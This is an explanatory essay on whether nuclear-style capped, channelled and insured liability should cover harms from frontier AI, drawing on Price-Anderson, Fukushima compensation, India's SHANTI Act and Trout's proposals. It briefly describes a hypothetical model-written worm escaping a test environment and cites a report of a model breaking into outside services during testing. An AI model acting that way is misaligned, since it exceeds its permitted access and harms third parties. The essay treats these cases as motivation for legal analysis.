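# Whether capped and channelled liability would work for harms from frontier AI

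## What a capped and channelled liability regime is

A capped and channelled liability regime is a set of legal rules for paying the victims of large accidents. The law names one party in advance, and that party must pay for the damage whether or not it was careless, but only up to a fixed sum. Most such regimes also require it to hold insurance for that sum. Governments adopted these regimes for nuclear power from 1957 onwards, and limits on shipowners' and airlines' liability are older. Some scholars now want the same arrangement for companies that build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Others want those companies to face unlimited liability, or doubt that liability and insurance can do much about the largest risks.

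*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of researchers at an AI company who prompt a new model to write a computer worm, to find out whether it can, and the worm gets out of the test environment. Suppose that the worm spreads through hospitals, factories and payment systems in forty countries and does $300 billion of damage to three million people and firms, none of whom had dealt with the company. A capped and channelled liability regime would change whom they can sue, what they must prove, and how much money they receive.

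### The ordinary law

Without a special regime, the answers come from tort law, the law of civil wrongs other than breach of contract. In the United States this is mostly state law made by judges, and it already applies to AI companies.

The victims may sue anyone whose conduct helped to cause the harm. Here that is mainly the developer, the company that trained the model. If the worm had come from a product that another firm built on the model, the victims could also sue the deployer, the company or person that puts a model to use. The law professor Gabriel Weil explained in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, that most American states apply joint and several liability. This lets a victim collect the whole award from any one defendant, who then has to pursue the others for their shares.

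Negligence is the usual ground for a claim. The victims must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused their loss in a way the developer could have foreseen. Breach of a safety statute or an industry standard counts heavily against a defendant. Causation can be harder to prove, since a person whose bank password is stolen may never learn that an AI system helped the thief. Van der Merwe and colleagues think a finding of negligence is plausible in the worm case, but they found little if any case law on general-purpose models, and they warn that judges sometimes hold back from imposing "enormous" liability because it seems unfair. Many of the worm's victims would also have suffered only financial loss, which negligence law protects against less well than injury or property damage. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*,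 wants courts to widen the duty of care to cover economic and emotional injury when a model behaves much as a human wrongdoer would.

Product liability is a second possible ground. It concerns defects in the product, so victims don't have to investigate what happened inside the company, and *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey 2024) recommends it for that reason. However, American courts have mostly declined to treat software as a product unless it is built into a physical one. The European Union has revised its Product Liability Directive with AI in mind and eased the claimant's burden of proof, but it never adopted a companion AI Liability Directive (Tran 2026, *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*).

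Strict liability is liability for harm without proof that the defendant was careless. American law imposes it on "abnormally dangerous" activities. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a tiger, which are uncommon and put other people at serious risk even when done carefully. Whether training or releasing a frontier model counts as abnormally dangerous is an open question. Porcaro (2026) argues in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* that it does. He points to an OpenAI model that broke into at least four outside services during testing, and says the company took nearly a week to notice that it was involved. He also admits that the doctrine has traditionally dealt with physical harm, not stolen data, and courts seldom extend it to new activities.

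Strict liability for AI companies gained support in the autumn of 2026, as Kahn reported in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (2026). A bipartisan group of senators has also pressed for liability by statute. Hawthorne suggests in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* that negligence may be the wrong test for harm that reasonable care cannot prevent.

Even if the victims win, they can collect only what the defendant has. A company that could owe more than it can pay is at least partly judgment-proof, and it can ignore losses beyond its assets when making decisions. Weil estimated in the AXRP interview that the largest liability policies cover about $10 billion. If the worm's developer can raise $40 billion and has a $10 billion policy, the victims share $50 billion, a sixth of what they lost, probably after years of litigation.

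### The parts of the regime

The nuclear treaties set out the alternative most fully. *Compensating Nuclear Damage* (Faure and Vanden Borre, 2008) traces its principles to the Paris Convention of 1960, whose members are mostly in Western Europe, and the Vienna Convention of 1963, which is open to all countries. The US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 achieves a similar result by different means. The operator, such as the licensee of a reactor or the owner of a ship, must pay. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a version for AI in which the developer of a frontier model must pay.

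The operator is strictly liable, so courts no longer have to work out from current research what a careful laboratory would have done, though victims still have to prove that the accident caused their loss. The Paris Convention allows the operator few defences. It excuses the operator for accidents caused by war or insurrection, but not by terrorism. Trout would remove most defences for AI developers too, though a developer could still argue that a claimant wrongfully caused the harm or failed to limit it. His rule would apply only to what he calls a critical AI occurrence, an event that causes, or easily could have caused, catastrophic loss. Such an event might be defined by a sum of money, a type of technical failure, or damage to critical infrastructure. Ordinary law would still cover smaller harms.

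Channelling directs every claim to the operator in one of two ways. Under legal channelling, which the Paris and Vienna conventions use, only the operator is liable. It can normally recover its payments from a supplier whose faulty part caused the accident only if the supplier intended the harm or agreed by contract to bear it. Under economic channelling, which the United States uses, ordinary tort law still applies and a court may find the supplier liable, but the operator's cover pays. Nuclear Engineering International describes the two methods as incompatible, even though the operator pays under both.

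Channelling gives victims one place to send their claims. It also lets insurers commit more money, because they are covering the risk through a single policy. If the developer, the cloud host and the deployer each bought cover against the same worm, the same few insurers would underwrite all the policies, and one accident would trigger claims on all of them at once.

The cap, or limit of liability, is the most that the operator can be required to pay, whatever the actual damage. The Paris Convention set it at 15 million Special Drawing Rights, about $25 million at 2008 exchange rates. (The Special Drawing Right, or SDR, is the International Monetary Fund's unit of account, in which modern liability treaties state their limits.) A 2004 protocol replaced this figure with a higher minimum, so member states must now make their operators liable for at least €700 million. The treaty's official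 commentary explains that unlimited liability could easily ruin an operator without adding much to what victims receive. In Faure and Vanden Borre's account, the cap simply followed the amount that insurers were willing to cover.

A regime can omit the cap and keep its other features. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear liability* lists Germany, Switzerland and Japan as countries where the operator's liability is unlimited. German law also requires the operator to show €2.5 billion of financial security, according to the European Nuclear Society's *Liability for nuclear facilities*.

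That duty is a form of compulsory insurance, a legal requirement to hold insurance or other security up to a set amount as a condition of operating. It makes operators arrange a way to pay damages before anyone is owed them. Insurance also creates moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. Trout accepts that insurers' pricing and monitoring reduce this tendency but don't eliminate it.

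Victims must claim within a time limit. The Paris Convention gave them ten years from the accident, and the 2004 protocol extended this to thirty for death and personal injury, which matters for cancers that take decades to appear. A time limit lets an insurer close its books and release the money it has set aside for claims.

One court hears all the claims, normally a court of the country where the accident happened, and the other member states must enforce its judgments without a retrial. INLEX, an expert group that advises the International Atomic Energy Agency, gives the reason in *Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage*. When there is too little money to pay every claim, a single court can share it out fairly, much as in an insolvency, whereas separate courts would pay the first to sue in full and leave little for the rest. But some victims must then sue abroad. The rule also binds only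 states that have joined the treaty, and only after the treaty enters into force, which usually happens once a set number of states have ratified it. No American statute could stop a Brazilian court from hearing claims about the worm. If the worm did damage in forty countries, lawyers could also argue for years about where the accident happened.

Money above the operator's own layer may come from the industry, the state or both. The industry can contribute through a retrospective premium, which every firm pays after one of them has an accident. American reactor owners fund their second layer this way. Under a supplementary treaty to the Paris Convention, the country where the reactor stands pays the next layer, and all the member states together pay the one above it. A government backstop is public money that a government has promised for such losses, or that people expect it to provide.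 *Promise, Peril, and Procedure* (Dobbins 2019) notes that Congress has undertaken to do whatever it finds necessary to compensate the public if an American nuclear accident exhausts the private layers. That undertaking does not commit Congress to a particular sum.

### The bargain

Lawyers often describe these parts as a trade. In the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' description of the American version, operators accept strict liability in return for capped damages, a time limit and insurance at manageable premiums. Victims give up the chance of more money and more defendants in return for a payment that is more certain and should come sooner. INLEX concedes that an individual victim might prefer a free choice of defendants and courts, but it bases its case for the regime on accidents with many victims in several countries.

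Victims do not negotiate this bargain. A legislature makes it for them, before anyone knows who they will be.

If liability in the worm case were capped at $100 billion, and insurance and an industry pool backed the whole sum, victims would prove that the worm caused their losses, file in one court, and recover a third of what they lost. Under ordinary law they might have recovered a sixth, or nothing if the jury thought the developer had been careful. The victims would bear the other $200 billion unless a government covered it. The $100 billion is ten times the largest policy in Weil's estimate, so the pool or the state would have to supply most of it.

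### Kinds of cap, and what a cap is not

The nuclear cap limits the total paid out per incident, so if claims exceed it, each victim gets only a fraction of their claim. A per-victim cap limits what any one person can recover, as the Warsaw Convention of 1929 did for airline passengers. This gives the operator a known maximum liability only if the number of victims is limited, as it is on an aeroplane. Three million victims at up to $50,000 each could cost the worm's developer $150 billion, and the next worm might reach thirty million people. The weakness of a per-incident cap is that somebody has to decide what counts as one incident. If the worm keeps producing new variants for six months, the developer will argue that a single cap covers all of them, and the victims will reply that there were several incidents.

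Some caps are breakable, meaning that they no longer protect a defendant whose conduct is proved to be bad enough, such as wilful misconduct. The limits for airlines and shipowners have usually been breakable, but the Paris Convention's is not. A breakable cap leaves the worst offenders liable for damages above the cap. However, it also brings back the trial about fault that strict liability was meant to avoid, and the operator can no longer treat the cap as the most it will ever owe.

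A cap differs from immunity, under which victims get nothing from the protected party. Section 230, an American statute, for example, gives websites immunity from claims over what their users post. No similar law covers software in general, according to the Hyperdimensional newsletter essay *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*.

A cap also differs from a safe harbour, which protects a defendant that has followed certain rules. A legislature can create a safe harbour, but by default American courts treat compliance with regulations as necessary but not sufficient to escape liability. If the worm's developer had run every test that a statute required, a full safe harbour would leave the victims with no claim against it. Under capped strict liability, they would collect up to the cap whether or not it had run the tests.

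Bankruptcy also limits liability, at a figure that no legislature chose. Trout defends caps by arguing that, since liability in practice stops at what the defendant can pay, a cap well above that amount, with compulsory insurance, is better than nominally unlimited liability. Whether victims gain therefore depends on the size of the cap. If a developer could pay $50 billion, an insured cap of $100 billion would double what victims receive, while a cap of $20 billion would leave them $30 billion worse off. If the developer could pay $150 billion, even the $100 billion cap would leave them $50 billion worse off than a successful negligence claim would.

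## The nuclear regime and what accidents have shown about it

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 so that victims of a catastrophic reactor accident could collect compensation, and so that the threat of enormous claims would not keep private firms out of nuclear power. The Paris and Vienna conventions later drew on the Act, and Trout uses it as a precedent for AI.

Insurers at the time would cover a plant for about $60 million. Congress promised another $500 million of public money and set the cap at the total, $560 million. According to a history that Dobbins quotes, Senator Clinton Anderson and a committee staff director chose the $500 million without hard evidence, as the "halfway point between zero and a billion dollars". Anderson told a hearing that he had wanted a figure that would not frighten the country. A government study published in 1957 put the worst property damage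 at up to $7 billion, but Congress did not change the cap.

### The American layers

Each American reactor site now carries $500 million of liability insurance, the most that the market offers. The only seller is American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the average premium for a site with one reactor at about $1.1 million in 2025. The average across all sites was about $1.5 million, or 0.3% of the sum insured.

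If an accident costs the public more than $500 million, the owners of all the large reactors pay a retrospective premium of up to about $158 million per reactor. The scheme covers 95 reactors, one of which no longer operates. If a court finds that the money may still not be enough, the owners pay a 5% surcharge.

| Layer | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance for the site | one policy | $0.5 billion |
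| Retrospective premiums | 95 × $158 million | $15.0 billion |
| Surcharge | 95 × $7.9 million | $0.75 billion |
| Cap per accident | | about $16.3 billion |

The money in the second layer would arrive slowly. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), a briefing for Congress, no owner has to pay more than $24.7 million a year for each reactor. The pool could therefore raise about $2.3 billion a year and would need nearly seven years to raise the full amount. If the same cap had applied to the $300 billion computer worm, the victims would have recovered about 5% of their losses, mostly in instalments.

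The yearly limit exists because one company's accident could otherwise bankrupt the others. The financial analysis in a draft report to Congress found that some owners, especially small companies and those with several reactors, might be unable to pay if the yearly premium rose above $50 million per reactor. Hanson (2021) approved the draft as the NRC's chairman in *Notation Vote Response Sheet*.

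Above $16.3 billion, victims would depend on Congress's promise to help. The Act names no source of funds for this, and Dobbins points out that the Act also leaves unclear whether anyone could enforce the promise. In *Duke Power* (1978), opponents of nuclear power argued that the cap deprived future victims of their constitutional rights. The Supreme Court upheld the cap, partly because Congress had promised to act if the money ran out. The Court described the cap as a "starting point" for Congress but gave no sign that it would order Congress to pay.

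The federal government no longer provides part of the accident cover for large reactors, as it did in 1957. Congress created the industry pool in 1975, and the pool replaced the public money as it grew. By November 1982, when the NRC licensed the 80th large reactor, the private layers exceeded $560 million and the government's share had fallen to zero. The cap has risen since, mainly because the law now adjusts the retrospective premium for inflation every five years. But it falls whenever a reactor leaves the pool, and the number of operating reactors dropped from 110 in 1996 to 94 in 2020.

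For reactors below 100 megawatts, the cap is still $560 million, and the government still pays what insurance does not cover. The cap was worth about $5 billion in 2019 money when Congress set it, so inflation has removed almost nine-tenths of its value. The cap would apply to some of the small reactors that companies now want to build.

In 2024 Congress extended the Act by forty years, to the end of 2065. The draft that Hanson approved had recommended an extension of only ten years, so that Congress could review the Act as reactor technology changed. The expiry date matters only for new reactors, because those already in the scheme stay covered for as long as they operate.

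Because the Act uses economic channelling, the owner's cover would pay even if a supplier's faulty valve caused the accident. In return, every other property and liability policy in the United States excludes nuclear accidents.

State law decides most questions of liability. However, the NRC can declare an accident an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", and the owner then loses most of its defences. Victims have to prove only their injury or damage, its cost, and that the escaped radiation caused it. No court can review the NRC's decision, so if the NRC declines to make the declaration, victims may have to prove negligence. Trout's critical AI occurrence would also need an official to decide when the special rules apply.

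### Treaties, and channelling without a cap

The Paris and Vienna conventions use legal channelling, so the valve-maker would owe the victims nothing. A third treaty, the Convention on Supplementary Compensation, accepts either method, and a special clause allowed the United States to join without giving up economic channelling. States adopted the convention in 1997, and it came into force in April 2015. Each member must have a national compensation system broadly like the American one, and all members contribute to an extra fund if one of them has a serious accident.

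The extra fund would add only about $57 million after an accident in the United States, compared with $16.3 billion from the domestic layers. Congress decided in 2007 that American nuclear suppliers, who gain from predictable liability rules abroad, should pay the American contribution to the fund. In 2025, the Department of Energy was still working on a formula for dividing the bill among them.

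Japan has had by far the worst accident of any country that channels liability without a cap. *TEPCO Fukushima Daiichi accident* (Burns and Vásquez-Maignan, 2012) sets out the Japanese rules in force when the Fukushima reactors melted down in 2011. The operator alone was liable and had to hold ¥120 billion of financial security for each site. Private insurance provided this security for ordinary accidents, and a state indemnity contract provided it for natural disasters. The operator had a complete defence if the natural disaster was grave and exceptional.

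### Three Mile Island and the American record

The worst American accident was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Insurance adjusters were ready with money by the time the governor recommended that pregnant women and families with young children leave the area. They advanced living expenses to the families who left, some of whom later returned what they had not spent. The insurers also paid more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages, and settled a class action over economic losses. The last of the litigation ended in 2003.

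The insurers paid about $71 million, of which $42 million was compensation and $29 million was expenses. This was about half of the first layer at the time, which the NRC's fact sheet gives as $140 million and the draft report as $160 million. Cleaning up the plant cost about $973 million, which liability insurance did not cover because it was the owner's own loss. The NRC responded by requiring owners to insure their own sites as well, now for at least $1.06 billion.

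Three Mile Island is good evidence that a nuclear insurance pool can pay evacuees quickly when an accident does little damage outside the plant. Insurers have also proved willing to stay in this market. Between 1957 and 2018, they handled 243 alleged incidents under their nuclear policies, paid about $522 million in losses and expenses, and increased the cover they offered.

But no American accident has used up the first layer. The owners have never had to pay a retrospective premium, no judge has had to ration the pool among claimants, and Congress has never had to keep its promise, so nobody knows how well these parts would work.

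The absence of a catastrophe is also weak evidence of how likely one is. Dobbins reports that reactor owners' analyses generally put the worst releases at no more than about one per 5,000 years of a reactor's operation. Roughly a hundred large American reactors have run for about forty years each, or about 4,000 reactor-years in total. If the true rate were one in 5,000, there would be a 45% chance of no such accident in that time. If the rate were twice as high, the chance would still be 20%. Dobbins also cites researchers who think the official estimates are much too low.

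The same kind of analysis suggests that the cost of a severe accident could exceed the cap. The draft report collected plant owners' estimates of the economic cost outside the plant in the most extreme accident they had modelled, which ranged from $6.05 billion to $56.8 billion depending on the plant. The industry could pay every claim at the lower figure, but victims would bear more than two-thirds of the loss at the higher one unless Congress intervened.

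The way the law counts accidents could change that result. The Congressional Research Service calculates that if three reactors at one American site released radiation together, as happened at Fukushima, the cap would be $47.8 billion, because the second layer would apply once for each reactor. The operators of the same 95 reactors would have to pay all three contributions.

### Who paid for Fukushima

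Soon after the accident, Japan's government said that there would be no ceiling on the liability of the operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), and that TEPCO should not benefit from the natural-disaster defence (Electricity Forum, *TEPCO faces $25 billion in liabilities*), so TEPCO was liable for all the damage.

TEPCO had paid about ¥11.55 trillion (about $83 billion at 139 yen to the dollar) by 25 April 2025, according to its *Records of Applications and Payouts for compensation of Nuclear Damage* (2025). Most of this was in the category for businesses and sole traders, which also includes decontamination costs. TEPCO has handled more than a million applications from individuals and over half a million from businesses.

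Less than 2% of the money came from arrangements made before the accident. TEPCO's notice to investors, *Financial Assistance from the Nuclear Damage Compensation and Decommissioning Facilitation Corporation* (2026), lists ¥188.9 billion from the state's indemnity contract and about ¥11.55 trillion in grants from a public body that the government set up after the accident.

The grants work much like loans. The government issues bonds to fund the public body, which repays the state over many years. According to RNA News, the repayments come from a general contribution by TEPCO and the other power companies, a special contribution by TEPCO alone, and profits from selling the public body's shares in TEPCO. When Japan's Board of Audit examined the scheme, the government had issued ¥13.5 trillion of these bonds, and about ¥8 trillion was still outstanding. TEPCO pays no interest on the money,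 as The Japan Times (2018) noted, so the public bears that cost even if the industry eventually repays the full amount.

The general contribution works much like an American retrospective premium, since companies not involved in the accident help to pay for it. Unlike the United States, Japan had to create its scheme after the accident, while people were already living in evacuation centres.

TEPCO also survived. The rescue plan aimed to protect its bondholders and keep its shares on the stock exchange, although shareholders were expected to go without dividends for several years. Claims Journal (2011) reported that the trade minister denied this was a bailout and said the purpose was to pay victims quickly and keep the electricity on. The plan was both a bailout and a way to compensate victims, because a bankrupt TEPCO could not have paid them ¥11 trillion.

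Fukushima confirms Trout's point that liability in practice stops at what the defendant can pay, but it does not show that a cap would have served victims better. Because TEPCO's debt had no upper limit, the government had a reason to keep raising money as the claims grew. If the law had capped liability at ¥120 billion, victims would have had a legal right to about 1% of what they received, and the rest would have depended on political goodwill. For both sides of the argument, the important failure was that Japan required financial security worth only a small fraction of what a bad accident could cost.

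### Attempts to sue in American courts

Channelling is meant to protect suppliers as well as organise claims. In the United States, two groups tried to sue General Electric (GE), which had made reactors for the Fukushima plant.

American service members who had helped with the relief effort sued TEPCO and GE in California, saying that radiation had harmed them. TEPCO argued that the Convention on Supplementary Compensation required the case to go to Japan, but the treaty had come into force four years after the accident, and the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court rejected the argument in 2017. Japan's government had told the court that lawsuits abroad threatened its compensation system. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the US State Department thought the case could continue.

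GE relied on the Japanese channelling rule, under which only TEPCO could be liable, and TEPCO asked the court to defer to Japan's legal system. The trial court dismissed the claims against both companies, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissals in May 2020, as Morgan Lewis' *Lessons from the Ninth Circuit's Recent Fukushima Ruling* (2020) explains.

The other case was a class action against GE for losses in Japan. The First Circuit appeals court upheld its dismissal in April 2020. JURIST's *Federal appeals court dismisses case against GE over Fukushima nuclear disaster* (2020) notes that the plaintiffs, like millions of others, had already received money from TEPCO. In a passage quoted by LexBlog, the court reasoned that Japan offered them full and fair compensation "regardless of which entity ultimately foots the bill".

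So channelling protected GE even in a foreign court with no treaty to enforce it. However, the First Circuit's reasoning depended on Japan's system paying people. If a country channelled all claims to an operator with no money, neither the country nor its suppliers could count on the same treatment.

### India's experiment with supplier liability

India's Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage Act of 2010 made the operator strictly liable up to a cap of 15 billion rupees. Unlike the usual nuclear rule, it also let the operator, after paying the victims, recover money from a supplier whose defective equipment or materials had caused the accident.

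Foreign reactor makers were reluctant to sell to India on these terms. Norton Rose Fulbright's *SHANTI Act* calls the rule a key reason, because it exposed suppliers to open-ended liability. The problem for suppliers was the operator's right of recourse. A cap on the operator's liability does little to protect suppliers if the operator can recover its payments from them.

In December 2025 India's parliament replaced the 2010 law with the SHANTI Act, which also opens nuclear power to private companies. The Act removes operators' right to recover from suppliers over defective equipment and replaces the single cap with caps ranging from 1 billion to 30 billion rupees, depending on the size of the plant (Toppo, 2025, *The Sustainable Harnessing and Advancement of Nuclear Energy for Transforming India Bill*). The government covers the difference between the operator's cap and 300 million SDR,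 according to the law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas (2025).

The new Act should eventually show how much the old recourse rule mattered. *Back in Play*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that American companies can now compete for Indian contracts, but also that renewable power with storage is usually cheaper than new reactors. If foreign suppliers still stay away, liability was not the main obstacle. It is too early to tell. Officials were still drafting the rules in July 2026, so the government had licensed no private operators, according to Webindia123's *Govt informs Parliament no private nuclear licences granted as SHANTI Act rules* (2026). The draft published in August would have experts review the caps every five years, according to The Pioneer's *DAE mandates insurance cover for nuclear operators* (2026).

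The courts may not uphold the caps. Retired civil servants and scientists have asked India's Supreme Court to strike down both the caps and the suppliers' exemption, citing an earlier judgment that hazardous industries have absolute and unlimited liability. Roy's *Courts can override liability caps under SHANTI Act for nuclear accidents* reports that at a hearing in August 2026 the chief justice remarked that, whatever the Act provided, a constitutional court could still decide what compensation was fair. This was not a ruling, but an insurer or supplier would be unwise to treat the cap as certain.

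### Is the cap a hidden subsidy?

Critics of the Price-Anderson Act say that it subsidises nuclear power. Without the cap, a plant owner would have to insure against the largest accidents or risk losing the company, and either would be expensive. The cap moves the risk of the largest accidents to the public without any payment appearing in the federal budget.

The critics have not agreed on a figure for the subsidy. A 2016 study for the Department of Energy, cited by Dobbins, called it potentially substantial but highly uncertain. The study estimated that by 2005 the subsidy had been worth at least as much as the Atomic Energy Commission's total spending on civilian reactor research between 1954 and 1972.

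Some rough arithmetic shows why estimates can differ so much. The yearly value of the uncovered risk is the chance of a severe accident multiplied by the damage above the cap. Suppose the chance is one in 5,000 per reactor each year. If the accident costs $6 billion, the damage is below the cap and the uncovered risk is worth nothing. At $56.8 billion, it is worth about $8 million per reactor each year. At $200 billion, roughly the draft report's figure for the cost of Fukushima, it is worth about $37 million, or more than thirty times the average premium for a single-reactor site. If the chance is one in 100,000, these values fall to a twentieth.

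Supporters reply that the Act has cost taxpayers almost nothing and has kept electricity cheaper. *Nuclear industry critics take aim at liability cap extension* (Frazin, 2024) quotes the head of the American Nuclear Society as saying that ending the Act would mean more expensive power and higher carbon emissions. The low cost to taxpayers doesn't show that the Act isn't a subsidy, since free insurance has value even in years when nobody claims. Supporters come close to conceding that it is one when they say it keeps electricity cheaper, because a subsidy would have that effect.

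A better reply is that the arithmetic above assumes owners could pay for any accident. If a company worth $10 billion caused $200 billion of damage, most of the loss would fall on the public even without a cap. The Act also makes other reactor owners contribute, whereas under ordinary law the owner of a reactor in Texas would normally owe nothing for an accident in Ohio. Victims of that $10 billion company would probably receive more compensation under the Act.

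Victims would do worse under a cap if the company responsible could pay more than the cap. BP agreed to pay $20.8 billion after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, more than the entire American nuclear industry would owe for an accident at one reactor.

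## The case for capped, exclusive and insured liability for developers

In a short paper for a workshop at a 2024 machine-learning conference, Trout proposed making developers of frontier models liable for critical AI occurrences under rules modelled on those for American nuclear reactors. Their liability would be strict, exclusive and limited, and they would have to insure it. He gives separate reasons for each feature, and some reasons are much better than others.

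### Why the developer should pay

Scholars of law and economics usually want to place liability on the least-cost avoider, the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply. Trout relies on earlier studies of ordinary AI accidents, which tended to find that the developer is that party. Deployers can prevent some accidents too, but they can do less as models become more autonomous and as developers come to know more about the models than deployers do. A hospital that uses a model to schedule operations cannot retrain it and has probably never seen its safety tests.

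Trout thinks the developer is even more clearly the least-cost avoider for catastrophes than for small accidents, but he says little to support this. The claim is convincing for the $300 billion worm, which escaped from the developer's own test environment. It would be less convincing if a power company had given a model unsupervised control of a grid, because the company could have kept an engineer in charge.

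He favors strict liability partly because it is more predictable and leaves less to litigate. He also uses the legal theorist George Fletcher's principle that people who impose far more risk on others than they receive in return should pay for the harm even if they were careful. The worm's victims had exposed its developer to no comparable danger.

Trout gave a further reason in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026). Under a negligence rule, an insurer can save money by making carelessness harder to prove. After some cyberattacks, lawyers supplied by insurers have stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the hacked company, to avoid creating evidence against it. When liability does not depend on fault, insurers have more reason to spend money on prevention. Trout cites workers' compensation, which made employers liable for injuries in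 the 1910s, and a 50% fall in injury rates between 1926 and 1945. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the figures begin years after the law changed and do not show how fast injuries were falling before then.

Trout would make the developer exclusively liable, mainly for the same insurance reason that supports channelling liability for nuclear reactors. He expects exclusivity to lower premiums and increase the cover available.

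### Why the liability should have a limit

Trout's main defence of the cap is that bankruptcy already limits liability, which is also an argument about deterrence. A developer with $40 billion loses $40 billion whether its model does $50 billion of damage or $500 billion, so it has no extra financial reason to guard against the larger accident. If the law capped liability at $100 billion and required insurance for the whole sum, an insurer would have to price the risk of damage between $40 billion and $100 billion, and the developer would pay for it in premiums. If safer developers paid lower premiums, the scheme would deter carelessness more than nominally unlimited liability does.

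But this argument depends entirely on the insurance. Without it, a developer with $40 billion would behave the same under a $100 billion cap as under no cap. A legislature could also require $100 billion of insurance and leave liability unlimited, as Germany does for nuclear reactors with a smaller sum. Trout therefore needs other reasons for the cap.

One argument for a cap is that premiums would be prohibitive without it, because the risks are so large and uncertain. The German example weakens this argument too, since insurers can limit what a policy pays out even when the law does not cap liability.

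Another argument distinguishes care, meaning precautions such as longer testing or better containment, from activity, meaning how many models a developer trains and how widely it releases them. Trout thinks that spending on safety stops responding to liability at some point, presumably because the developer has already taken the precautions it knows about. A cap much greater than $200 billion would then be unlikely to produce more care, and would lead developers to reduce their activity instead. He offers the figure as an illustration and gives no data or calculation to support it.

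Less activity is bad only if the activity was worth having. Trout argues that it is, because frontier AI benefits many people who never pay the developer. If developers bore all the harm they caused but received only part of the benefit, they would build too little. By 2026, though, he was counting reduced activity among the advantages of insurance, because premiums that rose with the scale of a company's operations would help to slow the industry's race. Both claims could be true if developers do too much under present law and would do too little under unlimited liability. But Trout has not estimated the benefits and harms, so there is no way to tell whether $200 billion would lead developers to do the right amount.

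Trout's defence also requires the cap to be well above what the developer could pay. It would be for most start-ups, but it may not be for Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Trout puts the net assets of each in the hundreds of billions of dollars. He treats the cap and exclusive liability as optional in that paper.

### Compulsory insurance and the winner's curse

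Compulsory insurance would make developers pay in advance for harm they could not afford to compensate afterwards. It would also prevent adverse selection, in which low-risk customers decline cover, leaving insurers with the high-risk ones and driving up premiums. Trout expects insurers to inspect developers and press for safer practices, because there would be too few past catastrophes for them to rely on statistics.

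His most distinctive argument for a mandate is the winner's curse, an idea from auction theory that he takes from van der Merwe and colleagues. When several oil companies bid for a field of uncertain value, the highest bidder is often the one that overestimated its value most. Something similar may happen among AI developers. Suppose five companies honestly estimate the chance that a new kind of model will cause a disaster, and their estimates range from 0.5% to 5%. The company with the lowest estimate will probably spend least on precautions and release its model first. If releasing early brings customers and investment, the market leader will tend to be the company that most underestimated the danger.

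This would weaken any liability rule that takes effect only after an accident, including unlimited liability, because a company that underestimates the chance of a disaster will also underestimate what it is likely to owe. With insurance, the company instead pays a yearly premium calculated by an outsider. Insurers also tend to charge extra when a risk is uncertain, which Trout interprets as protection against a winner's curse of their own.

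The argument is plausible, but Trout has no measurements of how far the leading developers underestimate risk. Companies can also lead because they have more computing power or better researchers, in which case their lead is weak evidence about their judgement. Competing insurers could make the same mistake, because the one that most underestimates the risk will quote the lowest price. A single insurance pool would avoid this, and Trout expects insurers to form one because none could cover the risk alone.

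Trout is now a research fellow at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that arranges insurance for businesses that meet its AI safety standards. A former Anthropic employee and two partners founded the company and raised $15 million, according to The Star's *What if AI goes rogue?* (2025). Trout published the 2024 proposal before the company's public launch, and a research charity, not an insurer, supported the work. He has since become more flexible about the order of steps, and in 2026 he suggested that developers should first form a mutual, a non-profit, customer-owned insurer, and that governments should consider a mandate if this failed.

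### Losses that nobody can insure

A cap on liability doesn't settle who pays for damage above it. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government insure disasters too large for private insurers and charge developers for this coverage. Any developer using more than a set amount of computing power would have to pay a fee for each training run.

The fee would depend on the estimated risk. Under Price-Anderson, the government's indemnity fee depended on a plant's maximum power output, so being careful did not lower an owner's fee. Trout would estimate the risk of AI disasters by regularly surveying experts, including the developers. Each expert would give an estimate and predict how the others would answer. Under a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, experts would earn more for answers that proved more common than the group had predicted. If the method's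 assumptions hold, answering honestly is the best strategy for any expert who expects enough of the others to do the same.

Developers would still want low fees, so Trout suggests ignoring a company's own answers when the government calculates what that company owes. Developers would then be tempted to exaggerate the danger of competitors' models, which is one reason he wants independent experts to form the large majority. The scoring method also cannot check answers against events. If honest experts share a mistaken view, the fee will be wrong, and the error might go unnoticed for decades if the disaster has never happened before.

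If a disaster killed everyone, the government would have nobody to compensate, so the fee would work only as a tax on dangerous training. Trout would spend part of the revenue on safety research. He prefers the fee to Weil's proposal of punitive damages for smaller accidents related to uninsurable risks, because he doubts that courts could judge that relationship reliably or that developers would understand what the awards required of them.

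### The European Parliament's version

The European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) predates Trout's proposal and is the official text closest to it. The resolution asked the European Commission to propose a law and included a full draft. Members passed it on 20 October 2020 by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions.

Under the draft, operators of high-risk AI systems would be strictly liable and would have to carry insurance. The Commission would review the official list of high-risk systems at least every six months. Operators could not defend themselves by showing that they had been careful or that the system had acted autonomously, but they could rely on force majeure, meaning an extraordinary event outside their control. Operators of other systems would be liable unless they proved that they were not at fault.

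The European Parliament recognised two kinds of operator. The frontend operator benefits from using the system and has some control over the risk. The backend operator continuously defines the technology's features and provides data and essential support. For example, a delivery company that flies an autonomous drone is the frontend operator, and the software firm that keeps the drone's navigation model up to date is the backend operator. A pedestrian injured by the drone could claim full compensation from either company. Whichever one paid could then recover part of the money from the other, according to how much control each had.

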